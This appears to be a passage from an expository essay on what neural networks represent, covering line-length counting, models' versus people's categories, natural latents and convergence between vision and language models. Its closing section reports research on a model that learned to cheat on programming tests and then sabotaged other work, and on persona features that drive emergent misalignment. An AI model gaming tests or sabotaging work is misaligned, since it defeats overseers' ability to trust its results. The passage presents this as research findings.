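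A simple probe could read the count from the network's activity almost perfectly, but this shows only a correlation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore edited an early layer, deleting the dimensions that carry the count. The model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. As a baseline, they deleted the same number of random dimensions.

They then left the aluminium text unchanged and replaced the activity for 42 characters with the average activity for other counts. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, as did replacing the activity for the number of characters remaining.

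Finally, they looked for text that would disrupt the counting. Some of the heads that normally attend to the last line break also attend to "@@", which can mark a new place to count from in records of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium text, without changing the length of the line, drew these heads away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction came mainly from computer code, and pairs that drew more of the heads' attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

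These results meet Shea's standard for representation because the correlation with line length explains how the model succeeds, and a wrong count explains why it breaks a line in the wrong place.

Claude 3.5 Haiku had further training after pretraining, so this study alone does not show that learning to predict text produced the count. But Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Eric Michaud and others on Pythia, a family of models trained only to predict text. That work identified 400 main skills in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million adjustable numbers, and predicting line breaks was one of them. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that, among other openly available models, size alone does not determine how well a model handles line breaks. It is still unclear how Claude combines the widths of several earlier lines into one limit.

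### Comparing models' categories with people's

Categories such as furniture are less clear-cut than the length of a line, and a model could predict text about chairs and lamps quite well without grouping them as people do. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models with ratings that Rosch and other psychologists collected in the 1970s. The ratings cover 1,049 items in 34 categories and record how good an example of its category each item is.

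The researchers recorded each model's internal activity for the name of every item. A program then grouped items with similar activity, using as many groups as people use. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement with the human categories and 1 means identical groups, the models averaged about 0.45 at the input layer and 0.55 at their best layer.

BERT, a small model that learned by filling in missing words, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times its size. Even Word2Vec, a much simpler system that learns from which words appear near one another, did about as well as modern models. Models therefore seem able to learn the broad categories from fairly simple patterns in which words appear together.

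The models matched people's judgments much less closely on which members are typical. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item, such as "robin", was to the name of its category, such as "bird", in a model's internal activity, and correlated this closeness with the human ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. It was even lower in the layers that best separated the categories.

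However, closeness to the category's name may be a poor measure of what a model has learned about typicality. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of a category. Across 14 categories, the most popular answer made up 75% of the models' answers and 34% of people's. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, but only 31% of people's first answers. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but appeared in only 3 of 828 answers from models. The models and people had the same favourite in only five of the 14 categories, although 92% of the models' answers were ones that at least one person had also given.

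Other internal measures match people's judgements better. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) used differences between a model's internal states to predict how people would split when classifying an event as probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable, and reports that the models' representations reflect human judgements.

#### Whether human categories are inefficient

Shani and colleagues also asked how well each set of categories balances simplicity against detail. They scored a division of *n* items into groups by

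score = [log₂ *n* − (1/*n*) Σ *n*_c log₂ *n*_c] + β × spread

where *n*_c is the number of items in group *c*, and the spread is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. The part in brackets is how many bits of information an item's group gives about which item it is. For eight items in two groups of four, this is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. For four groups of two, it is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Smaller groups need more bits but have less spread, and β, which the researchers set to 1, determines how much the spread counts. A lower score is better.

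The groups derived from the models always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that the models compress aggressively, while people accept some inefficiency in return for richer and more flexible concepts.

The comparison favours the models because the program that formed their groups works by making the spread small, which is part of the score. People did not form the category of furniture for that purpose. A better score also didn't go with better performance on a general knowledge test. Whether a category wastes information depends on what its users need the information for, and human categories can look efficient by another standard. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) describes a proposal by Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues that the colour words of human languages come close to the best possible trade-off between keeping the vocabulary simple and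 telling a listener which colour the speaker means.

#### Training for tasks that keep changing

People seldom know in advance which features they will need. A painter might need to know an apple's colour, while a hungry person needs to know that it is a fruit. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) tested whether this need for flexibility helps explain how people represent what they see.

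The study used four existing image-recognition networks and kept their connections fixed. A second network received the output of one of these and was trained on more than 7,000 tasks, each based on a concept such as small animals or things made of fabric. In each task, it had to classify 120 images in sequence as belonging to the category or not, and it received the correct answer after each one. It was not told which concept applied, so it had to infer the concept from the answers so far, as people do in category-learning experiments.

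The second network began by reweighting and recombining the image features. After training, the researchers kept only this first step and compared its output with the original features. For all four image networks, the reweighted features better predicted nearly 4.7 million choices in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures. They also better predicted how 91 people learned new categories from feedback. When 82 people learned which pictures earned more reward, the improvement was clear for only two of the four networks.

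To check whether practice with meaningful categories could produce these gains by itself, Demircan and colleagues trained another network on the same tasks. This network had a separate output for each task, so it never had to work out which concept applied. Its features usually matched people's choices less well, and they were also worse at predicting activity in the later visual areas of three people's brains. Having to find the relevant feature quickly therefore seems to matter, as well as the tasks themselves.

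Tasks based on textures and parts of objects generally improved the match with behaviour less than tasks based on high-level concepts did. The high-level concepts came from CLIP, a network that learned from pictures paired with captions, so some human categories were already present in the training. The experiment used image networks rather than language models, so it does not show that a demand for fast learning would change a language model's categories in the same way.

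### Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

The broad agreement between models and people might arise because there are only a few good ways to divide up the world. If so, every capable learner should end up with much the same concepts, whatever its goals. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a similar argument about neural networks. They argued that as networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even when one learns from pictures and another from text, because both are learning about the same world.

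John Wentworth has long argued for a similar idea, which he calls natural abstraction. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give exact conditions under which one learner's concept is sure to have a counterpart in another's. They consider a *latent*, a variable that a learner does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two observations and Λ is the latent, the conditions are

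*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

*H*(Λ | *X*₁) = 0 and *H*(Λ | *X*₂) = 0

Here *H* is entropy, the amount of uncertainty that remains. The first condition, mediation, is that once we know Λ, learning one observation gives us no more information about the other. The second, redundancy, is that either observation alone determines Λ. A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. In practice the conditions hold only approximately.

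The temperature of a gas in a closed container is a good example. Measuring any moderately large portion of the gas gives nearly the same temperature. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the exact motions of the molecules in one portion by measuring those in a distant portion.

Everyday categories fit these conditions less neatly. Suppose *X*₁ is an animal's wing and *X*₂ is its beak. Either one is nearly enough to identify the animal as a bird, so "bird" roughly satisfies redundancy. It does not satisfy mediation, because even among birds, a large wing makes a large beak more likely. Knowing the species would remove much of this link, but redundancy would then require that the wing alone and the beak alone each be enough to identify the species.

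Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two observations, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it. Each observation is enough to work out Alice's latent, so the two observations share that information. Bob's latent must contain everything they share, because otherwise the observations would not be independent given his latent. Bob can therefore recover Alice's concept from his latent, which may also contain much other information.

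They also prove the converse. Bob could use either the first observation or the second as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice can therefore be sure of a translation only if her latent can be recovered from either observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The result holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The same side is nearly always more common in both batches, unless the coin is close to fair. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side, compared with 1 bit for the outcome of a fair flip.

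The theorem shows when translation is possible, but it doesn't show that learners will converge. Alice and Bob must already make the same predictions and divide the world into the same two observations, and a natural latent may not exist. Wentworth and Lorell only suggest that learners with limited capacity will often use natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that carry everything the two observations share. The definition doesn't involve goals, so it suits categories that follow correlational structure but gives no reason to expect "things to save from a fire" to be a natural latent.

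#### Neighbours and distances

Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues as evidence that networks converge in practice. Koepke and colleagues, whose own findings are less favourable, list further results that researchers often take as support. For example, a simple mathematical map can connect an image network to a separately trained language model, and some methods can match pictures with words without any paired examples.

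The main test uses pictures with captions. For each picture, researchers list the ten other pictures that a vision network represents most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly to the picture's own caption. The score is the share of the listed pictures whose captions are also listed.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some other measures of similarity rise with a network's size even when nothing real is shared. Networks whose layers have more dimensions score higher by chance, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and recalculated the score. They then counted only the part of the real score above a threshold *T* that shuffled pairs rarely exceeded:

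corrected score = (score − *T*) / (1 − *T*)

with zero as the minimum. On 1,024 pairs and 204 combinations of models, a common measure of overall similarity had correlated at 0.86 with the language model's ability. After the correction, the correlation was 0.45. For shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things are near one another, but not on the distances between them.

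In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison mixes up two differences, that between nearby items and the whole collection, and that between which items are neighbours and how far apart items are. So they also examined the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network, which describes the whole collection without requiring the distances to match. Models agreed on these links too, and stronger models generally agreed more.

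You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|ln *D*₁ − ln *D*₂| / τ)

where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are its lengths in the two models, relative to the other distances in each, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If one length is double the other, the link counts for 0.5 when τ is 1, and for practically nothing when τ is 0.01. As the test became stricter, agreement fell and the advantage of stronger models faded, both for close neighbours and for the whole collection.

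#### Finer distinctions

In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour can be a poor match. The closest thing to a picture of a car may be any other vehicle, so two models can agree simply because the collection contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the same queries but increased the collection to 15 million. The share of the ten nearest neighbours that the models had in common fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. In the larger collection, a vision network's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make of car.

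Agreement between two vision networks or two language models stayed stable as the collection grew. Agreement between vision and language also stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of its size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that pictures and text lead to the same broad categories but to different arrangements within them. They also found that greater ability in recent language models no longer brought much closer agreement with vision.

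The difference may come from the data rather than from the networks' limitations. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, describe two photographs of small birds on branches. On a scale where 1 means internal activity in the same direction and 0 means unrelated activity, the captions had a similarity of 0.97 and the pictures −0.06. For two city scenes, the pictures were similar but the captions were different. Across many such pairs, the gap between vision and language was about three times as large as the gap between two language models.

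Gideoni and colleagues also tested analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". In a model that captures this analogy, the states for Paris and France differ in about the same way as the states for London and the UK. A linear map, which only reweights and adds signals, would carry any exact analogy over from one model to another. On 15,455 analogies, every language model placed the right answer among its ten best guesses more than 75% of the time, while every vision network did so less than 45% of the time.

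The researchers conclude that no linear map can translate all the concepts, and that larger models won't change this. The second claim has weaker support because it depends on future training data differing in the same way. Some of the analogies also put vision models at a disadvantage, because a few photographs can hardly show what makes France a country.

How well vision and language models agree also depends on the picture. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026), they agreed more on pictures that several vision networks represented alike, up to twice as much in some cases. Perhaps some things lend themselves more than others to being categorised in only one way.

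These results count against the strong claim that capable learners end up with one shared representation. They support the weaker claim that learners agree on broad categories, which fits what Shani and colleagues found when they compared models with people. But this agreement may not come only from the structure of the world. Language models learn from text that people wrote using their existing categories, so a model could learn the category "furniture" from us even if nothing in the world favoured that grouping. Agreement between a language model and a vision network trained without captions is better evidence that the world's structure plays a part, although people also chose what to photograph.

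### What later training by reward changes

The wording of a prompt can change how a language model groups things, as it did in the maze study, but the model's connections stay the same. Training by reward changes the connections themselves. The basic method is a policy-gradient method, like the one that trained some of the game-playing agents, and it changes each connection in proportion to

(reward − expected reward) × slope of ln *P*(answer)

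The second factor also drives pretraining, except that the model's own answer has replaced the text.

Training can therefore reward only answers that the model already sometimes gives. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and training samples 16 attempts, the chance that any of them succeeds is only 1.6%. We expect such training to begin by changing how the model uses the features it already has.

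In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Andrew Lee and colleagues used pairs of texts to train GPT-2, an early language model, to prefer the less abusive one. They trained it directly on these preferences, without a separate reward. Afterwards, the parts of the network that promoted abusive words had hardly changed. The training had shifted the network's activity so that it mostly bypassed those parts, and the researchers could make the model produce abusive text again by making them easier to activate.

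Reward training often seems mainly to make a model's existing solutions more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues gave models problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, before and after reward training. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more of the problems when both had many attempts. However, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training on more varied tasks led to solutions that the original model failed to find even in many attempts.

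In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI examined the internal features of models that had been trained to give bad advice on one subject and had begun to misbehave on others as well. A feature associated with morally questionable characters in ordinary text had become more active. Strengthening this feature caused misbehaviour, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour. Pretraining would favour such a feature because information about the character speaking helps a model predict what comes next.

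A feature of this kind might also explain why Anthropic's model, after learning to cheat on programming tests, began to sabotage other work. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding a model for wrong answers could produce similarly broad misbehaviour. But they compared internal features before and after training in models that had learned from written examples of bad advice, so it is less certain that reward works through the same feature.
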